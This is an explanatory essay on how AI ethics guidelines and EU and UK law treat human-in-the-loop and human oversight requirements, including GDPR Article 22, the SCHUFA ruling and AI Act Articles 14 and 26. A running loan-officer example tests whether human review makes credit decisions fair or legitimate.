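# Human-in-the-loop, human oversight and human-centric design in AI ethics guidelines, and whether they make decisions fair and legitimate

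## What the requirements respond to and what the human is there for

Human-in-the-loop, human oversight and human-centric design are requirements that AI ethics guidelines, and the laws that followed them, place on AI systems that help make decisions about people. Human-in-the-loop means that a human can intervene in each of the system's decisions. Human oversight means that a human monitors the system, judges its outputs and can step in. Human-centric design is broader and makes human values, rights and wellbeing the purpose of the design. Organisations also use these requirements to defend a decision as fair or legitimate because a human took part in it.

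### A refused loan

Suppose someone asks a bank for a small personal loan. The bank's AI system compares the application with records of past borrowers and produces a credit score, an estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay. A loan officer looks at the score and the file and refuses the loan.

If the system had refused the loan by itself, this would be an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person in which a computer system determines the outcome. Here the system provides decision support, which means it gives a score or recommendation to a person who formally decides. That person's role may be only formal. An officer who rejects everyone below a certain score and accepts everyone above it is hard to tell apart from a program with the same rule.

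The usual reasons for wanting a human officer involved are worries about error, bias, opacity and rigidity in automated decisions. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price 2023), a study of how American and European law treats people who work with algorithms, gives examples of each. Its example of error is MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used to look for fraud. With no human involved, MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, charged them with fraud, and began to take money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not answer. A later audit found an error rate of 93 percent. Where a human had reviewed the accusation, 44 percent of the alleged frauds were still wrong. The gap is weak evidence of what the reviewers contributed, because the reviewed cases may have differed from the others in ways unrelated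 to the review. Even if review explained the whole gap, a 44 percent error rate would be poor support for relying on it. The state nevertheless settled a lawsuit by promising to involve a human in every fraud determination.

Bias is harder to spot than error, because a biased score can be statistically accurate. Systems can pick up bias from their designers, from data that cover some groups poorly, and from data that accurately record existing inequality. If people from one district have repaid loans less often because employers there closed, a credit score that reflects this can predict repayment well and still penalize an applicant from that district who has never missed a payment.

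Opacity is the difficulty of finding out why the system gave its output. Some machine-learning models are so complex that even their builders cannot explain a particular result. The loan officer may then know that the score is low but not why.

Rigid treatment comes from applying a general pattern to a person it does not fit. Crootof and her co-authors describe a system that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. At the bank, the applicant's missed payments might all date from one stay in hospital. A score that counts missed payments cannot take this into account, but a person who reads the file can see that they are weak evidence of whether the applicant will repay.

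Crootof and colleagues argue that a human and a machine working together do not simply pool their strengths. The combination changes what the human does and brings new problems, such as a demand for constant vigilance, which people are poor at. They use the name "MABA-MABA trap" for the reasoning that a human should be added because humans seem good at what the machine does badly. The name comes from an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

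### From guideline to statute

An AI ethics guideline sets out how people ought to develop and use AI. Expert groups, companies and governments have all written such guidelines. Unlike a law, a guideline creates no legal duty, so nobody can sue or fine a company merely for ignoring one.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote the guideline that matters most for the European rules. The European Commission set up the 52-member group in June 2018 and asked it for two documents, one on ethics and one on policy and investment (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The group published a first draft of the ethics document in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019.

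The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and lists seven requirements for it. "Human agency and oversight" is the first, while "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" and accountability are separate requirements. A system has to meet all seven, so a bank does not show that its lending is fair just by arranging for human oversight.

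The group said its Guidelines were "not meant to provide legal advice". Larsson (2021), in *AI in the EU*, quotes this statement but still treats the Guidelines as a tool of governance, and later events supported his view. After a trial with outside organisations in the second half of 2019, the group turned the requirements into a self-assessment checklist for developers and users of AI, which it published in July 2020. The European Commission proposed an Artificial Intelligence Act on 21 April 2021, and Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, count the Guidelines among the texts that foreshadowed it. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal, human oversight would be one of the mandatory requirements for high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring.

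The EU AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, acknowledges the Guidelines' influence in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that give a law's reasons. *Recital 27* describes the seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles". Recital 7 states that the common rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act).

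ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #3b* compares the 2021 proposal with the Guidelines and lists human autonomy, explainability and non-discrimination among the requirements that the drafters left out. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) points out that the Guidelines tie human oversight to human autonomy, whereas in the Act its aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The paper also finds that the Act mentions fairness five times in 144 pages and does not define it in the binding part.

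### Fair and legitimate in what sense

The statute doesn't define fairness, so much depends on which kind someone has in mind. Outcome fairness, which lawyers often call substantive fairness, concerns how errors, benefits and burdens fall on people and groups. In the loan case, the question is whether the bank wrongly refuses reliable borrowers from one group more often than from another. Outcome fairness itself has competing versions. As Corrêa and colleagues explain, individual fairness requires similar predictions for people with the same attributes, while group fairness requires proportionally similar results for groups such as women and men. If the groups differ in the attributes that the score measures, a bank may be unable to satisfy both.

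Procedural fairness is fairness in how someone reaches a decision, whatever the result. For the loan applicant, it depends partly on whether the officer heard about the hospital stay before refusing. The Government of Canada's *Principles of procedural fairness* include notice, meaning enough information to take part in the process, and a reasonable opportunity to present one's views and have the decision-maker consider them. When the stakes are high, they may also include a coherent explanation of the result. Writers on AI sometimes use the term more narrowly. *Am I Being Treated Fairly?* (2025), following the wording of the Guidelines, describes procedural fairness as the ability to contest decisions and seek redress against the AI system and the humans who operate it.

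On one view, a fair procedure is worth having only because it tends to produce correct results. One rule in English law comes close to this view by requiring a judge who reviews an administrative decision to refuse relief if the official's misconduct very probably made no significant difference to the outcome. Crummey's *Why Fair Procedures Always Make a Difference* argues that this is a mistake about political morality, and that fair procedures have value of their own. Applied to the bank, the argument would give the applicant grounds to complain about an officer who never listened, even if the loan was a bad risk and any careful officer would have refused it. If only results count, a human reviewer who never improves a decision contributes nothing, but on Crummey's view the reviewer might still matter, provided that the applicant actually gets a hearing.

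Legitimacy is a separate question about the standing of whoever decides. Normative legitimacy is a decision-maker's actual right to decide and to have the decision respected. In the loan case, the bank has it if it has the right to settle the application in this way, so that the applicant ought to accept the answer. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the decision-maker has that right, which here means the applicant's belief that the bank has it.

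People can be wrong in either direction about whether a decision is fair. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) starts from the observation that people may see a process as unfair even when it is fair by some objective standard. Crootof and colleagues worry more about the opposite error. They cite an experiment by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw a decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the origin of the data mattered far more to them than who or what decided. Crootof and colleagues infer that involving a human could make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the human's reasons are accurate. That effect might satisfy a bank that wants fewer complaints, but it should not satisfy an applicant who wants to know whether the refusal was right.

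### Nine roles for one officer

Policymakers who ask for a human in the loop rarely say what they want the human to do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price give nine examples of roles the human might fill. The loan officer could fill any of them, or several at once.

| Role | What the human is there to do | The loan officer in this role |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, fit the output to the circumstances, counter bias | Sees that the score includes a stranger's debt |
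| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Suspends scoring after every score drops overnight |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Tells the applicant why the bank refused |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | Meets the applicant and listens |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | Answers for a wrongful refusal |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risks | Signs a form that records a human review |
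| Friction | Slow the process down | Takes an hour over each file |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human in work | Keeps a post that the bank would otherwise cut |
| Interface | Connect people with the system | Types in the details and reads out the result |

Only some of these roles concern the quality of decisions. The friction role slows decisions down for the sake of caution. The warm-body role exists to benefit the officer, and it can leave applicants worse off if the officer makes more mistakes than the system would. Crootof and her co-authors suspect that many humans in the loop currently play the stand-in role, in which it doesn't matter whether they check anything.

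The roles also call for different powers. To correct errors, a human must be able to change the result. To justify a decision, the human must understand how the machine reached its output but does not need the power to alter it. Someone who is there to absorb blame needs neither, and may only have to be present. An officer can therefore be well equipped for one role and useless in another. An officer who sees a full breakdown of the score but has no authority to depart from it can explain a refusal clearly to the applicant, but cannot correct it if it is wrong. If the officer has that authority but sees only the score, they could reverse the refusal but have no grounds for doing so.

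Dignity is the least settled of the nine. On a strong version of the argument, having a human decide is enough to show respect for the applicant, who would otherwise be treated only as data. On a weaker version, which Crootof and her co-authors find more palatable, the human protects dignity by doing something, such as taking account of individual circumstances or giving the applicant a chance to object. If the weaker version is right, an officer who does none of this does not protect the applicant's dignity just by being human.

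People also have reasons to misdescribe the human's role. Professionals who want to keep their jobs can say that they are needed to catch errors, and sometimes they are. But if the aim is to catch errors, a regulator could instead demand a better algorithm, and people tend to overlook that option when an argument about jobs is presented as one about accuracy. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) starts from the assumption that oversight is not an end in itself and that the human should improve something. Unless someone specifies what the human should improve, no one can check whether the human has succeeded.

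### Requiring a human and justifying a decision

Two claims often appear together in this debate. The first is that a human must be involved in a decision, and the second is that this involvement makes the decision fair or legitimate. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) makes the first claim, deriving from human dignity a demand for a genuine human in the loop in all consequential decisions about people's rights and wellbeing. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) sets out the hopes behind the second, that oversight can promote dignity, legitimacy and accountability, and that people trust a system more when they hear that a human takes part. It also warns that this approach assumes humans can oversee algorithms effectively, although studies have found that they do it poorly. The point about trust supports only a claim about perceived legitimacy.

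The second claim does not follow from the first. A requirement concerns how the bank must organise its lending, and someone can accept it for reasons of dignity, or as a precaution, without believing that it makes every refusal right. To justify this refusal, one has to add that the officer, in this case, filled a role that bears on its fairness or legitimacy. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes what happens when people skip that step: they take human review as protection against system error, with little examination of what the review consists of. It also notes that rules exempting systems with a human role give organisations an incentive to merely claim a "human in the loop". A bank could meet such a rule with an officer who confirms refusals all day and never opens a file, which would leave the applicant with the hospital stay no better off.

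## Human-in-the-loop and when a decision counts as human

The officer who never opens a file may still be a human-in-the-loop under the 2019 Guidelines' definition, which requires only that the officer can intervene. EU data protection law sets a stricter test, under which that officer's refusals probably count as automated decisions. The bank's obligations to the applicant depend partly on whether a refusal counts as automated.

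### Three models and their engineering origin

The High-Level Expert Group's Guidelines distinguish three arrangements. Human-in-the-loop means a human can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. Human-on-the-loop means a human can intervene during the system's design and monitors its operation. Writers who use the term usually assume this person can also intervene while the system runs. Human-in-command means humans can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider social and legal effects, and can decide whether, when and how to use it.

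At the bank, an officer in the loop receives each application with its score and can approve or refuse it before the applicant gets an answer. An officer on the loop monitors the system while it answers applicants by itself, and suspends it if refusals in one district suddenly double. The managers are in command if they decide whether the bank scores small loans at all and how much discretion its officers have. A bank can have all three arrangements at once, but only the officer in the loop can prevent a particular applicant from being refused. An officer who monitors refusal rates won't learn about an applicant's circumstances, such as a hospital stay.

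The Guidelines state that human-in-the-loop, meaning human intervention in every decision cycle, is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. They add that a system needs more testing and stricter governance when humans have less control over it.

*Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to weapons engineering and its work on control loops, in which a system repeatedly measures an error and corrects it. A gunner who keeps adjusting a sight to follow a moving target is part of such a loop. In 1954 the researchers Birmingham and Taylor noted that human operators adapt to badly designed equipment and make it work. This adaptability also makes operators' behaviour hard to describe mathematically, so the two researchers wanted the operator's task to be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". Birmingham favoured replacing the operator with a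 mechanical part wherever feasible. The earliest printed use of the phrase that Anderson and Fort found is in a 1958 US Naval Research Laboratory report.

The phrase later spread to simulations, robotics and machine learning, where from the early 1990s it could mean a person who trains an algorithm. "Human on the loop" appeared in print in 2000, in research on devices that let people feel virtual museum objects. By 2011, engineers were using it for people who monitor the planning of drone missions. "Human in command" seems to have entered the AI debate with the Guidelines.

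Anderson and Fort conclude that these terms are poorly suited to ethics because they mix two ideas of the human, as a component of a machine and as its supervisor. The Guidelines keep only the second idea. But in practice a supervisor can easily become a component. An officer who receives a low score and sends out a refusal is doing roughly what Birmingham and Taylor's amplifier does, yet still meets the Guidelines' definition as long as they formally have the power to intervene.

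### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22(1) gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

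The idea is much older than the GDPR. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) traces it to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's conduct on automatic processing that described their profile or personality. A second clause extended the ban to administrative decisions. In 1995 the EU's Data Protection Directive required member states to create a right against significant decisions based solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects". Huq finds that neither law had much practical effect and that the record contains little evidence of why the Directive's drafters wanted the rule.

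Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may take a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

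Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, including health data. If a bank wanted its fully automated system to consider the illness behind the applicant's hospital stay, it would normally need the applicant's explicit consent to use that information.

If a human takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. The bank then doesn't need an exception, and the applicant doesn't get the right to human intervention that comes with two of the exceptions. The rest of the GDPR still applies.

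Article 22 may soon change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also allow organisations to use the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision. A loan applicant could then no longer argue, as they can now, that automation was not "necessary" for the contract because an officer could have read the file.

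EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objects that the proposal replaces a prohibition that has limited exceptions with a conditional permission. The EU's data protection bodies also want to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. By contrast, Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, calls the point about contracts the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22. He reports that the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, returned to the "right not to be subject" wording in a draft of 21 May 2026 and moved the contract point into a recital.

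None of this is law yet, and as of December 2026 Article 22 still has its original wording. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that Parliament will probably do so in February 2027.

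### When the score is already the decision

Many banks buy credit scores from an agency. The agency calculates the score and the bank decides whether to lend, and each can say the other is responsible when an applicant complains. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in SCHUFA (case C-634/21) on 7 December 2023.

A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

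The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated this probability automatically. The effect on the applicant was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient.

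The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, an applicant could ask the bank how the score was calculated, but only the agency would know, and it would not have to answer. By treating the score as the decision, the Court placed the duty to explain on the agency. It also described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, so an applicant does not have to object for it to apply.

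A German court had reached the opposite result under the 1995 Directive. According to Huq, it decided that credit scoring fell outside both the Directive's rule and the German law that implemented it. This was apparently the only German decision to touch on the right.

SCHUFA leaves open how "strongly" a lender must rely on a credit score for the score itself to count as an automated decision. Suppose two banks buy the same score from an agency. One refuses everyone below 600, while officers at the other read the files and lend to a third of the people in that range. The agency does the same work for both, but the score looks like an automated decision at the first bank and may not be one at the second. An agency's legal position can therefore depend on how its customers use the score, which it may be unable to observe.

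American law has a similar rule. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult an algorithmic risk score in sentencing but held that it "may not be considered as the determinative factor" in deciding whether the community can supervise an offender safely. Huq reads this as a requirement for a human judge in the loop. Compliance is hard to check, because a judge who simply follows the score can still list other factors in the written reasons.

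### What "meaningful" adds

Under 2018 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22's rule on "solely" automated decisions "by fabricating human involvement". Human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the system's output without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

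AP's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) is a draft practical guide that the Dutch data protection authority consulted on until April 2025. Much of it concerns the information available to the human reviewer. An algorithm might treat an empty address field as suspicious when the person has a protected address, or take a misplaced comma for a sign of fraud. A human can recognise either mistake, but only if the process allows them to consider information the algorithm didn't use. If it doesn't, AP warns, the decision could still count as solely automated.

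AP also separates formal authority from the practical ability to use it. In one of its examples, a manager receives an automatic alert that an employee is underperforming and immediately sees that it concerns the wrong person, but has never received instructions for changing anything in the system. A reviewer can also lack the necessary competence. Without a general idea of how the algorithm reaches its results, the reviewer would have to redo the whole assessment to know how much weight to give its output.

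The guide is not a checklist, and AP emphasises that the answer depends on context. This is sensible for organisations that want to design a good process, but it leaves a refused applicant in a weak position, because the bank holds all the facts that matter, such as how much time the officer had and whether officers ever depart from the score.

In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, used "meaningful" differently. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, though the EDPS notes that the document offers no legal interpretation. An officer who reads every file and overrules a fifth of the scores, usually wrongly, has a real influence on the result, so the 2018 test would count those decisions as human. The officer's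 involvement would still not be meaningful under the EDPS definition, because it makes the lending worse.

Ben Wagner introduced the term "quasi-automation" in *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) for decisions in which a human serves only as a rubber stamp in an otherwise fully automated process. One of his cases is social media content moderation, where poorly paid workers often have a few seconds to judge a post that an algorithm has flagged. Wagner's concern was both legal and practical, since rules written for purely automated decisions stop applying once a human is present, even if that human changes nothing.

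EDPS uses the term more loosely, for human decisions influenced by a system's recommendations. Its example is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool. Influence alone seems too broad a criterion, because any useful decision support influences the people who use it. EDPS's recommendation is narrower and easier to defend. It is that where people rely heavily on a system's suggestions, the organisation should presume that the system decides by itself and organise its oversight accordingly.

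Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, such as a credit score. The government can also specify by regulation that certain kinds of cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

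The British definition is close to the European guidelines, but the consequences of a decision counting as solely automated are different. In the EU, a solely automated refusal needs one of the three exceptions. In the UK, the stricter conditions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. A British bank can automate other significant decisions if it tells applicants about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Whether the officer's involvement was meaningful therefore matters less in the UK, because the bank can usually refuse the loan lawfully even if it was not.

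### Contesting, opting out and excluding machines

People who demand a "right to a human decision" may want different things. *The right to human decision* examines versions endorsed by the African Union, the EU and governments including those of Canada, China and Uruguay, and identifies three main forms.

Under a right to contest, the system decides first and the affected person can then ask for a human review. The refused applicant would write to the bank, explain the hospital stay and have an officer look again. This costs the bank little, because officers review only the cases of people who complain. But applicants who do not understand the refusal, or do not know they can object, are left with the system's decision.

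A right to opt out lets the applicant choose a human decision-maker before any decision is made. To be useful, the right must specify whether the officer may still look at the AI system's score. If the officer may, the system can still influence the decision even though a human makes it. The applicant also has to know beforehand that the bank uses such a system.

A right to exclude machines bars them from making a whole kind of decision, whether or not anyone asks for this. France still has such a rule, descended from its 1978 law, which AP cites as a ban on algorithmic decisions in the legal domain. A comparable rule for credit might require loan officers to decide on small loans without any score. This would protect applicants who never complain, but it would also apply to those who would prefer a machine to decide.

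Article 22 combines elements of these forms. Huq describes it as a broad right to opt out, on its face. The SCHUFA ruling brings it closer to exclusion, because the prohibition applies even if the applicant doesn't request it. But the prohibition covers only solely automated decisions and allows exceptions. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the applicant is left with a right to contest the decision.

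Huq suggests that such claims are really about when humans are involved, since people design every automated system, choose its data and set its thresholds. An applicant refused by the bank's system lacks a human who steps in after the facts of the case are known, and either before the refusal takes effect or soon enough afterwards to reverse it.

### Four hard cases at the bank

An officer who has 30 seconds per file reviews 120 files an hour. AP holds that human involvement becomes less meaningful as the time gets shorter, but it does not name a minimum because the right amount depends on the decision. Thirty seconds may be enough to notice an extra zero in an income figure, but not to read a letter about a hospital stay and compare its dates with the missed payments. The same officer could therefore issue two refusals in one morning, one they could have changed and one they had no practical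 chance of changing. A bank could reduce the problem by letting officers set difficult files aside without penalty, but a daily quota would bring it back.

**An officer sees only the files that the system has selected, so it matters which ones the system decides alone.** If it refuses the lowest scores at once and passes on only the middle ones, the officer may review those applicants carefully, but nobody has looked at the people in the lowest group, and their refusals are automated decisions. If the system instead approves the highest scores and passes on everyone else, an officer reviews every application before it is refused.

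Selection can still influence the officer's judgment, because the officer sees only applications that the system did not approve. AP warns that whatever a reviewer learns first, such as a label marking someone as a risk, tends to anchor their later judgment. It suggests adding random cases that the system did not select for review. If these included some high-scoring applicants, the officer could no longer assume that a file was sent for review because something is wrong with it.

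An officer who never departs from the score may be approving it without review, or may read every file and agree because the score is accurate. The expected number of errors helps to tell the two apart. Suppose the score is clearly wrong for 50 of 1,000 applicants, and an attentive officer would notice each mistake half the time. That officer would depart from the score about 25 times. If the chances of noticing each mistake are independent, the probability of missing all 50 is one half to the 50th power, which is less than one in a quadrillion. The inference fails if the mistakes leave no trace in the file, because then even a careful officer would miss them.

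AP mentions a more direct check, in which reviewers make several decisions before they see the algorithm's output. If the officer disagrees with the score in one file out of ten when it is hidden, but never when it is visible, the officer is following the score in cases they would have decided differently. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output more than its reliability warrants, would explain this, as would fear of blame for departing from the score. The reason matters little under the 2018 guidelines, because a person who only applies the output has no actual influence on the result. If an outside agency supplied the score, this pattern would also be strong evidence that the bank "draws strongly" on it.

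**An AI system reviews a human decision.** Suppose the officer reads the file and approves the loan, and a system then checks the approval against past cases. If the system only flags the approval as unusual and the officer reconsiders, the officer is still deciding, with decision support that arrives late. If the system turns the approval into a refusal, the applicant has received an automated refusal, even though the officer took part in the process, because the officer chose to approve and contributed nothing to the refusal. A system that can only turn refusals into approvals doesn't raise this problem, because a human has already refused everyone the bank still refuses.

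Another version falls between these, though the bank's rules would not reveal it. The officer may formally dismiss any flag, but must justify each dismissal in writing, and it counts against the officer if the borrower later defaults. Accepting a flag requires no justification and carries no penalty. AP notes that people may hesitate to go against an algorithm when their organisation punishes mistakes harshly. After some months under these conditions, an officer might withdraw every approval that the system flags, and the bank would still record each refusal as the officer's own.

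## Human oversight and what the overseer must be able to do

An officer who withdraws every approval the system flags is still allowed to disagree with it but no longer does. Rules on human oversight try to prevent this by setting out what the overseer must be able to know and do. The 2019 Guidelines did so in general terms. The EU AI Act lists five abilities but does not say how well the overseer must exercise them, and the list will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

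### Oversight in three sets of principles

The Guidelines' requirement of "human agency and oversight" has three parts. If a system could damage fundamental rights, its developers should assess that risk before building it. Human agency means users should understand the system well enough to make their own informed decisions about it and, where possible, to challenge it. Human oversight should keep the system from undermining human autonomy or causing other harm, through a human in the loop, on the loop or in command.

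At the bank, the officer is the one who works with the system, so the part on agency protects the officer's judgment more directly than the applicant's. The applicant benefits mainly from the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, which the Guidelines take from data protection law.

The expert group's Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) turns the requirement into questions that an organisation answers about its own system. The questions cover whether users could come to rely on the system too much, whether there are procedures to prevent this, and whether the overseers have had specific training. They also cover whether the organisation can detect and respond to harmful effects, and whether there is a stop button or another safe way to abort an operation. A bank that gave its officers a one-hour course could answer yes to the training question,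 and nobody outside the bank would have to check what the officers had learned.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The first version gave a "capacity for human determination" as an example of a safeguard. The revised version refers instead to human agency and oversight, and mentions risks "arising from uses outside of intended purpose, intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse", as quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. However, a score that penalises people for having been in hospital can arise even when the bank uses the system as its maker intended. The OECD wording allows for oversight of such ordinary use but does not specifically mention it. A separate principle calls for ways to override, repair or safely retire a system that threatens to cause undue harm.

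UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) tells governments to make sure that they can always attribute ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity. Oversight therefore includes "inclusive public oversight" as well as oversight by individuals. A financial regulator could contribute to public oversight by examining a bank's refusal rates, without reading any applications. The Recommendation also accepts that people may hand over control to AI in limited contexts, provided that humans make that choice, though as a rule not in matters of life and death. Fully automated small loans could be compatible with this, as long as someone remained responsible for them.

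None of these texts is binding, and they address different audiences. ALTAI is for the organisation that builds or uses a system, the OECD text is mostly for "AI actors" in general, and UNESCO's is for governments. The AI Act had to be more specific about who has which duties, and to whom.

### What the AI Act requires of the provider

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys scoring software, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own software is both.

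The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can lead to someone being refused a loan as a high-risk use. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 explain that human involvement does not change a system's purpose and so does not affect its classification. A bank therefore cannot avoid the high-risk category by placing an officer between the score and the applicant. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, stops applying once a human takes a real part in the decision.

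The oversight requirement is in Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces as it stood in July 2026. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. Oversight must address risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Unlike the OECD wording, this expressly covers the applicant harmed by the score in ordinary use.

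The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A vendor of credit-scoring software might design a screen that hides the score until a bank officer has recorded a first opinion. It might also instruct the bank to have a second officer review certain refusals. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

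### Five abilities at the loan desk

Article 14 then lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider must make them possible, but whether an officer does them depends largely on the bank.

Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including noticing anomalies. The loan officer would need to know that the score counts missed payments without any information about their cause, and that it is less reliable for people with a short credit history. Monitoring is harder for one person to do alone. If the system wrongly marks down one applicant in 200 because it treats an empty employer field as unemployment, an officer who handles 40 files a day will encounter the error about once a week and may never notice a pattern, so someone at the bank has to review many officers' files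 together.

They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Act names this as a particular concern for systems that give information or recommendations to a human who then decides, as the officer does. Awareness is a modest goal, because an officer can know that people rely too much on scores and still do it. But "remain" suggests something more lasting than a single training session. For example, a bank could occasionally add files with known errors to the officer's queue and show the officer how many went unnoticed.

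Third, the overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly. If 12 in 100 applicants with a score of 540 fail to repay, an officer who reads that score as "this person will not repay" has misunderstood it. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools, such as a display of the factors that lowered the score. These tools help with only part of the task. The display can show that three missed payments lowered the score, but the officer has to learn about the hospital stay from the file or the applicant.

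Overseers must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The Act does not define these three verbs. One natural reading is that the officer disregards a score by judging the file without it, overrides it by approving an applicant whom the system would refuse, and reverses it by undoing a refusal already sent. This ability matters most to a refused applicant, because the other four cannot change the decision without it. An officer can also use it to refuse someone with a good score. Article 14 does not settle whether the bank may require a manager's signature for each override. If managers rarely sign, the officer can do little more than propose overrides.

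Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it, with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts "in a safe state". A safe state is easy to picture for a machine with moving parts but less clear in lending. Refusing everyone while the system is down would hurt applicants, and approving everyone could ruin the bank. The bank should probably hold the applications and have officers decide them by hand, which is possible only if it still has enough officers who know how.

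Article 14 refers to overseers in the plural, so a bank may divide these abilities among several people. That can be reasonable, because few banks would want every loan officer to be able to shut down lending. The danger is that loan officers will see the faulty files, but only a risk manager who never sees any files will have the authority to stop the system.

### Two people for a face match

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, or identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover credit scoring or a bank's face scan that only checks whether a customer is who they claim to be.

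The word "separately" is important. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches and each reviewer wrongly confirms 30 percent of them. If the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, about nine false matches get past both. If the second reviewer makes the same mistakes as the first, perhaps because both trust the system's label, 30 get past both, the same number as with one reviewer.

EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception may remove the second reviewer where a mistake does the most harm.

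### What the bank owes its overseers

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. The bank must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, and keep the system's automatic logs that are under its control for at least six months.

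The Act sets a stricter standard for overseers' competence than for staff knowledge in general. Under Article 26, the people who oversee a high-risk system must have the competence that the task requires. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, requires providers and deployers only to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", without guaranteeing any particular level of it.

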